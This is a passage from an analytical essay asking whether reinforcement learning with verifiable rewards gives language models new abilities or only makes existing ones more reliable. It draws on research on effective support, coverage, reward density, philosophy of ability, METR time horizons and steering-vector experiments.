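Some recipes use a weak penalty or none. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the answers with the highest reward and no longer keeps the model near its starting point. Others reset the reference, as in ProRL, the prolonged training recipe of Liu, Diao and colleagues, which periodically replaces $p_0$ with the current model. The reweighting factors from successive rounds multiply, so ten rounds at the same $\beta$ allow as much movement as one round at $\beta/10$.

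The derivation also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores the effect of shared parameters. Training on easy problems might raise the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is high enough for training to start sampling correct answers to it. This is the most plausible way for RLVR to reach problems that the model almost never solves at first.

Training on one problem can also lower the success rate on another. According to the formula, the success rate should rise on every problem that the model solves only some of the time, so pass@k should rise at every $k$. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, however, pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of samples or interference between problems.

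### Effective support

A more useful notion counts only the answers that a model produces often enough for someone to find them. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) apply this notion to questions rather than individual texts, calling a question accessible if the model's total probability of answering it correctly exceeds a chosen level $\epsilon$ under stated sampling settings. In practice, they draw $n$ answers and check whether at least one is correct. Training can therefore make a question accessible by raising the model's success rate from negligible to noticeable, even though the strict support has not changed.

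Wu and colleagues compared eight RL-trained models with their starting models on individual questions, mostly using thousands of samples per question. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that its starting model did. Both models solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. In all eight pairs, more questions were solved only by the starting model than only by the RL-trained model.

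Some of these gains and losses are bound to be noise. If both models solve a question at a rate of $1/n$, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it in $n$ samples, and the same chance that only the starting model does. But such noise would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of 48 to 175.

Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. They call post-training "elicitation" if it makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and "creation" if it changes the set. They distinguish four regimes:

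| Regime | Before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model produces the behaviour regularly, as with many output formats | Stabilise it |
| Tail reweighting | The behaviour appears only with repeated sampling | Select the rare successes and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success requires a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Change how the model generates answers, for example with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
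| Unsupported | The behaviour has no probability | Bring in new information, or start from a different model |

Supervised fine-tuning and RL can each fall under more than one row. Fine-tuning on a stronger system's solutions may expand what a model can reach, while RL may only make already common outputs more common. *TREK* (2026) combines the two. When all of a model's own attempts at a problem fail, a stronger model, or the same model with extra context, proposes solutions. A short round of distillation then trains the model on the verified solutions closest to what it already tends to write, and RL follows.

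The two lower rows of the table are less distinct from the second than they look. The unsupported regime, taken literally, is empty for a softmax model without truncated sampling. Li and Liu soften the definition by adding that "unsupported" only means unreachable for the current model, budget and training process. A barrier is also a matter of low probability. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, ordinary sampling succeeds about once in $10^{10}$ attempts, so the solution lies far out in the tail. The chain of steps matters because it allows a more efficient search. If a checker approves each step before the next begins, the same model needs about 500 single-step attempts.

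### Two theoretical results

#### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what pretraining has to achieve for later stages to work. They compare the pretrained model $\hat\pi$ with a distribution $\pi$ that contains good answers, and define

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

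This is the fraction of answers drawn from $\pi$ that the pretrained model makes at least $N$ times less likely than $\pi$ does, so lower is better. If a skilled solver writes a certain solution with probability 0.2 and the pretrained model writes it with probability 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000. The model covers that solution at $N = 10{,}000$ but not at $N = 256$.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a scorer picks the best one. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their analysis of pretraining assumes that good answers to the task appear reasonably often in the training data and that some model in the class under study matches the data distribution exactly.

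A model can have low average prediction loss and still have poor coverage, because the average gives little information about answers in the tail. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a model's overall match to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. A model that predicts the next token better can therefore be a worse starting point for repeated sampling.

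#### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies RL itself, but in a much simpler model. Every prompt has exactly one correct response, which is $N$ tokens long, and the vocabulary has $k$ tokens. The model is linear, meaning that training changes only a final layer of weights on top of fixed features. The paper also assumes that some setting of those weights scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin $\gamma$ when the earlier tokens are correct. The reward is 1 if the entire response is correct and 0 otherwise.

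If the base model gives a correct response probability $\alpha$, a version of policy gradient (the family of algorithms that includes GRPO) can raise it to $1 - \varepsilon$ with roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checks of the reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. The cost is therefore manageable unless $\alpha$ is tiny.

To measure how many reward checks learning requires across all prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ as the probability of a correct response at the boundary of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. If 5% of prompts have a success probability of one in a million or less, then $Q(0.05)$ is about one in a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any learner needs on the order of $1/(\gamma^2 Q(\varepsilon))$ reward checks to bring its average error below $\varepsilon$.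 For prompts on which the base model is no better than random guessing, $1/Q$ is $k^N$, where $k$ is the number of possible tokens and $N$ is the length of the response. With ten possible tokens and a response of 100 tokens, this is $10^{100}$.

Better pretraining does not avoid this in the worst case. Below a certain number of labelled examples, no pretraining method can guarantee a likelihood quantile better than random guessing. Ordinary pretraining already achieves the target error when the number of examples is well above that threshold, so RL has little left to improve.

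Rewarding partial answers avoids this exponential growth. If a checker can confirm after each token that the response is correct so far, the factor $k^N$ falls to about $N \times k$, or 1,000 in the same example. The arithmetic is the same as for the five-step solution, but here it has been proved. In a synthetic test with 32 clusters of prompts, four clusters started with a success probability below $10^{-12}$. Step-by-step rewards raised that probability, but whole-answer rewards never did.

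The theorem shows only that some hard cases exist, and real problems may be much easier, so it does not establish that RLVR on real models faces this barrier. Real mathematics problems also have very many acceptable solutions, and training a full network changes the features that the theorem holds fixed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu still find the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Both models have an estimated likelihood quantile of zero for the hardest problems. The researchers take this to mean that post-training did not extend the model's support. But they drew 64 answers per problem with both top-k and top-p sampling, and a problem with no successes in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

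### Changing the starting probability on purpose

Most RLVR studies take the model's starting probability of success as given. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) set it themselves. In their first task, the model had to produce the film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to suppress it, left a third unchanged, and then ran RL on all three. In the second task, they did the same with one AIME 2025 problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation.

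The sparse reward went only to complete successes, while the dense reward also gave credit for partial ones. For the quotation, the dense reward depended on how many single-character edits separated the output from the target. For the AIME problem, another language model checked the reasoning for five milestones. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Task and starting model | Before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
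|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unmodified | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suppressed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

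All four models with a raised probability of producing the quotation learned it from sparse reward, finishing between 92.5% and 100%, while all four suppressed models stayed at zero. Because they all began as copies of the same model, this is good evidence that the starting probability itself affects learning.

The results do not show a single threshold probability, however. A starting probability of 3.5% was enough for the quotation, but 3.9% was not enough for the AIME problem. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" with sparse reward, yet its success rate rose twentyfold, from about 0.5% to 10%. The outcome also depends on the algorithm. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a maze task with a starting success rate of about 0.02%, its own method learned more when it drew more samples per problem, while GRPO gained little.

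Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the base model, which they present as contradicting Yue and colleagues. Their figures support a weaker claim. Dense reward worked for models that started with success rates of 0.5% and 3.9%, where sparse reward had done poorly. At 3.9%, the unmodified model already solves the AIME problem about five times in 128 samples, so Yue and colleagues would count the problem as solvable before training. The quotation task is a much better test of the claim because the unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples. Its success rate remained at zero after training with dense reward.

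The suppressed AIME model is harder to interpret. It never gave the correct answer, 117, but its average dense reward climbed to about 0.6, which Clay and colleagues take as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. They may be right, but the scoring rule also awards exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, a near miss, regardless of the reasoning, so the average could reflect either better reasoning or a habit of answering 118.

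Even where dense reward worked, the checker used a list of milestones drawn from a correct solution, which is why Clay and colleagues call the setup idealised. Under Li and Liu's scheme, reward for intermediate steps is one of the additions that can get a model past a barrier, so success with it would not show that whole-answer reward can do the same.

### A boundary that moves with the budget

Every definition of effective support contains a number that someone has to choose, so one objection is that the boundary is arbitrary. Li and Liu accept that reach depends on the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the amount of computation. They conclude that anyone who claims a new capability should name the mechanism behind the gain, not just report it. Wu and colleagues respond by comparing both models under the same fixed settings. This makes the comparison fair, although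 a different budget could still reverse the result.

The answers a model can find may also differ from the answers it can learn from. *MInTRL* (2026) assumes that a correct answer can be too rare to turn up in a limited sample but still likely enough for the model to learn from once someone supplies it. If so, failing to find an answer by sampling the base model does not settle whether training with a little help could teach the model to produce it.

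The dependence on budget is a limited problem, because the probability of success shrinks quickly as solutions get longer. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, a budget 1,000 times larger allows only three more steps. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use this in their definition, which counts a prompt as within the base model's support if the probability of success shrinks no faster than polynomially as responses get longer. No realistic budget makes up for exponential decay, so their boundary does not depend on an exact number of samples.

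A fixed budget also sorts most cases clearly. With 1,024 samples, a model with a success rate above 0.3% will almost always solve the problem at least once, and one with a rate below 0.005% almost never will. The uncertain range between these rates spans a factor of about 60, while 470 orders of magnitude separate UNIFORM from a reliable solver, so we can still say that UNIFORM cannot write a proof. However, the RLVR dispute is largely about problems near the boundary of what is within reach, such as the AIME problem that one starting model first solved after 5,120 samples. The verdict on these problems depends on the budget, so the choice of budget needs to be justified. The best budget is probably the number of samples drawn in the training run, because RLVR can only reinforce successes that appear in those samples.

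## Whether rare success is ability and whether reliability is a gain

Suppose a base model solves a competition problem once in 10,000 samples, and RLVR raises the rate to one in two. Whether training gave the model a new ability depends on whether succeeding once in 10,000 samples already counted as having the ability.

### One bull's-eye

In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and cannot do it again. In Kenny's view, this player does not have the ability to hit the bull, so doing something once does not prove the ability to do it. By the same reasoning, one correct sample in 10,000 does not prove that a model has the ability to do a task. The model would probably succeed again within another 10,000 samples, but that does not distinguish it from the darts player, who would also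 hit the bull again if he lived long enough.

Alfred Mele distinguishes simple from intentional ability. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Intentional ability requires some control over the result. A model that has solved a problem once had the simple ability to solve it, but it had the intentional ability only if it had some control over reaching the correct answer. The success rate alone isn't enough to determine this, since a person rolling a fair die gets a six about one time in six without controlling the result.

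According to the "success view" in Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020), an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. An agent's track record, the share of her actual attempts that succeeded, is only evidence for this rate. Context determines which situations are relevant and how high the proportion must be.

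A modal success rate of 0.0001 is too low to count as an ability in almost any context where someone asks a question and wants the answer. But the same model has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 10,000 attempts, and a laboratory with an automatic checker might care more about that task. On the success view, the model can therefore lack the ability to answer the question in a single attempt but have the ability to answer it at least once in 10,000.

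Some abilities seem not to require reliability. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. An artist may produce innovative work only once or twice in a lifetime. Kenny himself allows that a single performance may be enough to show an ability in exceptional cases, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. By contrast, Jaster calls drawing a red card from a pack on request "mere luck", even though it works half the time.

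So these philosophers credit Bolt with an ability he rarely exercises successfully, but deny one to a person who succeeds half the time. Both judgments make sense if we compare how often someone succeeds with how often they would succeed without the ability. Anyone draws a red card half the time, and a bad darts player who keeps throwing will eventually hit the bullseye, but nobody crosses Niagara on a tightrope by luck. A success rate of one in 10,000 can therefore be strong evidence of ability on one problem and no evidence on another.

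### Successes that are luck

AIME problems are relatively easy to solve by chance because they have only 1,000 possible answers. A uniform guesser is right once in 1,000 tries, ten times as often as the model in the example. It has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer within 1,024 guesses, so it would solve about 19 of the 30 AIME24 problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 23. Real models do not guess uniformly in every sample, but a model that did so in only a tenth of its samples would reach one success in 10,000, so a correct final answer to an AIME problem at that rate is not evidence of ability.

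Researchers often treat rare success as evidence of ability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) argues that a model may fail on one attempt and still have the "latent ability" to solve the problem given more tries. According to the paper, pass@k tests whether the correct reasoning path exists anywhere in the model's output distribution. But the paper's pass@k counts correct final answers, so a model can pass by guessing, without reasoning correctly. The paper also stops at $k = 8$, which can miss reasoning the model does quite often, because a problem with no successes in eight samples could still have a success rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

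Reading the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did for their hardest solved problems, rules out many answers that are correct by luck, such as those that appear without a derivation or are right only because two errors cancel. The remaining solutions are much stronger evidence of ability, since random text almost never forms a valid argument.

But a valid solution can still be partly luck. Suppose a solution passes through 13 points where two continuations look equally promising and only one works. A model that chooses at random at each point will write a valid solution about once in $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ attempts. A grader would find nothing wrong with that solution, because the model can write every step. But the model has no control over which step to take, and Mele's intentional ability requires that control. To detect this, an evaluator has to read the failures as well and check whether the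 model takes the right branch more than half the time. An evaluator also cannot easily tell from reading a solution whether the model worked it out or memorised it.

### What reliability makes possible

The case for counting reliability as a capability in its own right is strongest for long tasks. If a task has $n$ independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability $r$, and one mistake ruins the result, the model completes the task with probability $r^n$.

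| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 200 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 1.4 billion | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 693 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step makes the feasible task about ten times longer. A model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step has learned no new kind of step, so anyone looking at single steps would say that training sharpened what it could already do. But its chance of completing a 200-step task has risen from almost zero to more than one in eight, which brings the task into the model's effective support by any practical standard. Whether the same training result supports the sharpening view or the expansion view therefore depends on whether researchers measure steps or whole tasks.

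Real tasks do not follow the formula exactly. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than $r^n$. The formula can also be inaccurate when $r$ is an average over tasks of different difficulty. If a model gets every step right on half of a set of 20-step tasks, and gets each step right 80% of the time on the other half, its average is 90% per step. The formula then gives a success rate of 12%, but the model will complete 51% of the tasks.

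Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, use the same formula to study how consistently a model succeeds when a question is reworded. They define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly across wordings with the same meaning. This is close to Jaster's modal success rate, with the wordings as the relevant situations. If a question has accessibility $A$, the chance of at least one success in five wordings is $1-(1-A)^5$ and the chance of five successes is $A^5$. Access@5 and Reliable@5 are the respective averages of these two quantities over a benchmark.

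The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 pairs with nearly equal average accessibility. Some of these reversals are due to arithmetic. With two wordings instead of five, the two scores would always add up to twice the average, so if two models had equal averages, the one ahead on one score would have to be behind on the other. The size of the larger reversals is more informative. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5, although their averages were within 0.1 points of each other.

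Luck complicates this comparison too. MMLU questions have four options, so a model guessing at random on each of five wordings would get at least one right 76% of the time. The same caution applies to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which defines a model's "latent maximum capability" as the share of questions it answers correctly under at least one wording. In some cases this is 30 percentage points higher than the model's original score, and the paper concludes that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. That is plausible for open-ended questions, but much less so where guessing is easy.

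Reliability also matters when nobody can check the answers. If a model writes 10,000 legal arguments and one is sound, a client who cannot recognise the sound one gains nothing from it. Taking the most common answer does not help if the right answer appears in 0.01% of samples and a particular wrong one in 30%, because more samples only make it more certain that the wrong answer will outnumber the right one. A model that is right 90% of the time is useful to this client in a way that the 10,000 samples are not, whether or not a checker counts as part of the model.

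### Time horizons at two success rates

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete depends explicitly on a chosen reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed with a given probability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR estimates this by running each model about eight times on each task and fitting a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time.

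In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the 80% horizon as just over three hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as four hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least four or five, depending on which 80% figure is used.

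The choice of success rate can also affect whether a new model counts as an advance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes METR's results for an earlier Anthropic model on an older set of tasks. The model's 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

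Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. The logistic curve gives a rough idea of what such data might look like. If $t_{50}$ and $t_{80}$ are the two known horizons, the horizon at success rate $q$ is

$$t_q = t_{50}\left(\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}\right)^{\log\frac{q}{1-q}\,/\,\log 4}$$

With $t_{50}$ at 16 hours and $t_{80}$ at three to four hours, Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of about 27 to 50 minutes at a 95% success rate and 4 to 10 minutes at 99%. These figures are only illustrative, because they extend the curve well beyond the success rates METR reports.

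Compounding errors cannot explain the whole gap between the models' 50% and 80% horizons. If a model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. That would be 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview and about an hour and a half for Opus 4.5, but both models' measured 80% horizons were shorter. This is probably because tasks differ in kind as well as in length, so the models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

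A 50% success rate can therefore describe very different models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model with a 60% pass rate on ten tasks. The model might always solve six tasks and never solve the other four. Or it might solve nine tasks on some attempts but no task on every attempt. Greater reliability would help the second model a lot, but the first is already fully reliable at every task it can solve.

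METR's figures also come from tasks that a program can score, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work inside AI companies at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These horizons differ from METR's partly because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field might finish up to ten times faster.

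### Whether training changes only the price

Defenders of the sharpening view can accept all this and still deny that RLVR adds a capability. On this view, a base model that writes a valid solution once in 10,000 attempts must already have the mathematics the solution uses, and RLVR supplies no worked solutions that could add to it. The base model's knowledge therefore explains the success, and training reduces the average number of samples needed for a valid solution from 10,000 to two.

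Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, distinguish accuracy (pass@1) from capability, a form of effective support with a threshold typically between 0.01 and 0.001. If RLVR only makes the base model's correct answers more common, fine-tuning the base model on those answers should have a similar effect. To test this, they drew 256 answers to each training problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, kept up to eight correct ones per problem, and fine-tuned the model on them.

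Accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 63.4%, while RLVR raised it to 74.8%. When Kim and colleagues instead fine-tuned the base model on the RLVR-trained model's answers, accuracy reached 74.2%. They conclude that RLVR produced good responses that were absent from the base model's output distribution.

The experiment counts against the simplest version of the argument, that training just makes the model repeat the base model's typical correct answers more often. But it does not show that the better answers were absent before training. The base model may have written them occasionally, and a sample of eight answers filtered only for correctness could easily have missed them. Unlike a single round of fine-tuning, RLVR also learns from wrong answers and draws new samples as the model improves.

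For a short problem, the two arguments are compatible because they answer different questions. The argument that training reduces the number of attempts needed is about where the trained model's success comes from, and most of it may well come from the base model. The argument from reliability is about what someone can do with the model. A person who needs the answer and cannot check it could not use the base model, however many attempts it made, but can start to use the trained model once it is right often enough.

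The two views conflict over long tasks. At 90% reliability per step, the base model would need about 1.4 billion complete attempts, on average, to finish a 200-step task once. Saying that it "could" do the task stretches the word almost to its limit. Someone who counts rare success as ability can correctly reply that a checker for each step would reduce the work to about 222 single steps, but the checker would then be supplying the reliability that the base model lacks.

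## Knowing how to do something and knowing when to do it

A model can fail at a problem even though it can carry out every step of the solution. It may know how to check a result or abandon a bad approach, but seldom do either. Some researchers think this is often true of base models. They propose that pretraining supplies the steps of reasoning, such as checking, backtracking and setting subgoals, and that post-training mainly teaches a model when to use them.

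### A base model with borrowed timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of two models. The base model writes the text, while a reasoning model, trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering, signals which kind of step should come next. Venhoff and colleagues argue that if the hybrid scores about as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been able to carry out the steps.

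They first needed a list of kinds of step. They collected about 430,000 sentences that reasoning models had written in answer to exam questions, and averaged the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between its layers) over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few active components. For an average activation $x$, it computes

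$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the three largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Autoencoders of this type usually have more components than the activation has entries. These had 5 to 50 components, so each one had to represent a broad type of sentence. A language model read examples of each type and gave it a name, such as "Answer Declarations". For one model, a person labelled 15 types without seeing those names, and 14 of the labels at least partly matched.

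For each kind of step $c$, the researchers then looked for a steering vector $V_c$, a direction that they could add to the base model's activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha V_c$$

They kept the base model's weights fixed and trained $V_c$ to make the steered model better at predicting the reasoning model's sentences of that type. They also trained one general vector on random samples of the reasoning model's text.

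When the hybrid answers a question, the reasoning model processes the text so far, the autoencoder identifies the most active kind of step, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model. In the 2025 version, the software tried several strengths $\alpha$ and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain over the base model.

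| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
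| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 | 12.0 |

People usually quote the last row, where steering 12% of tokens closed 91% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues ran three controls on that pair of models.

| Set-up | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
| General vector, random directions in place of the trained ones | 77.2 | 60 |
| General vector, trained directions, kind of step chosen at random | 77.8 | 63 |
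| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91 |

A single vector, the same for every kind of step, closes well over half of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues describe its effect as largely one of style and structure, such as more self-contained explanations. Choosing the kind of step to suit the moment, rather than at random, adds 6.6 points, or 29% of the gap. This effect is probably real, but the same base model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in another on the same benchmark, so the set-up alone can move scores by several points. The controls support the claim that the base model had much of what it needed, with weaker support for the claim that what it lacked was timing.

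### Reinforcement learning and distillation come apart

In 2026 the team published a heavily revised version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* at the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers nine pairs of models. In four pairs, the reasoning model was trained purely with reinforcement learning (RL); these are the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for these four pairs, with steering on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens, but recovered only 11% of the gap for distilled models. The steering vectors also fitted the text of the RL-trained models far better. The researchers conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation installs new ones. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation raised pass@k at large $k$ and RLVR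 did not.

The vectors' better fit is weaker evidence than it seems. RL-trained models tend to write much like their base models, while distilled models write more like their teacher. A small adjustment will bring a base model closer to text that already resembles its own, regardless of either model's capabilities.

The results also depend heavily on how the hybrid works. The pair with QwQ-32B recovered 91% of the gap on MATH500 in the 2025 version, but 14.3% in the 2026 version. Between the two, the team changed the prompt and used a small network to predict $\alpha$ instead of trying several strengths. It also reclassified QwQ-32B from RL-trained to "mixed" because the model's training also included SFT, so the final ICML abstract lists four RL-trained models where another ICML abstract of the same paper lists five. The new label is reasonable, but it moves a poor result out of the RL group.

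The 2026 prompt gives the base model only the question and the letter "A:", so that any reasoning comes from the steering. The reasoning models are told to reason step by step. The base model and the hybrid share a prompt, so the prompt cannot explain the hybrid's lead over the base model. But the difference in prompts may widen the gap between the base and reasoning models, which the hybrid then closes. Some of that gap may come from formatting problems like those Lambert suspected in small RLVR studies. In the smallest RL-trained pair, 28% of the steered positions on MATH500 were places where the model states its answer.

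Across the RL-trained pairs, steering mostly triggered calculation, planning and answer-stating, and rarely checking or backtracking. For example, one problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $|ax^2+bx+c| \le 1$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this looks too low, tries $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$, and gets the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model gets it wrong. The software steered six kinds of step in this solution, but checking was not one of them, so the base model produced the check without steering aimed at checking. The first coefficients it tried after the check were also the best possible ones, which looks more like recall than search.

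Backtracking may be harder to classify. Ward and colleagues (2025, summarised by MATS) found a direction that can steer a model fine-tuned for reasoning to backtrack, but not its base model. They infer that fine-tuning builds new circuits from representations the base model already had. If so, the base model had a representation that backtracking uses but not the ability to backtrack.

There is little independent evidence on the hybrid. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, rebuilt the 2025 version for the smallest pair and tested it on GSM8K. The base model scored 78.4%, compared with 83.8% in the original, and the hybrid scored 59.4%, compared with 80.8%. Nasvytis graded answers with a program that can miss correct ones in an unusual format, whereas the original code uses a language model to grade by default. Because the original also found no gain for this pair, the attempt cannot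 confirm or refute the main claim.

### What the timing signal carries

The timing in these experiments comes from the reasoning model, which reads the problem and everything written so far. The hybrid therefore does not show that the base model could have chosen the timing well. Similarly, if a student solves a problem while a tutor tells her "work that out" and "now try some values", her success shows that she can do those things when told, but not that she would have known to do them.

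Venhoff and colleagues argue that fifteen vectors hold too little information to dictate answers to hundreds of different problems. This is true of the vectors, but the software adds information by choosing among them at each steered token. A 500-token solution with steering on 12% of tokens involves 60 choices. Each choice among 15 vectors can carry up to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits, for a total of up to 234 bits, while a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about 10. The real total is surely much lower, since neighbouring tokens often belong to the same step. Nothing suggests that the choices encode answers, but they could carry a good deal of guidance about how to solve the particular problem.

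However, the signal is coarse. It can amount to "calculate" without specifying what to calculate. In the example above, the values 8, −8 and 1 came from the base model. So even in the hybrid, many of the important choices still come from the base model.

### Models that improve and models that stall

If RLVR teaches when to use a step, the model must already take that step sometimes, or training has nothing to reinforce. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B differ in this respect. They trained both models in the same way on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen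 solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to count four behaviours in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four more often than both Llama and a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Qwen's scores rose as checking and backtracking became more common during training, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

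To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours, then ran the same RL. Llama now matched or outperformed Qwen, and it did just as well when the solutions showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on filler text of the same length, left it at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

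RL also made backtracking and checking more common, and the other two behaviours rarer, in a model fine-tuned on all four. In a further experiment, less specific to the game, the team continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four behaviours. This model then improved about as much as Qwen during RL, whereas a version trained on similar text with few of the behaviours improved little.

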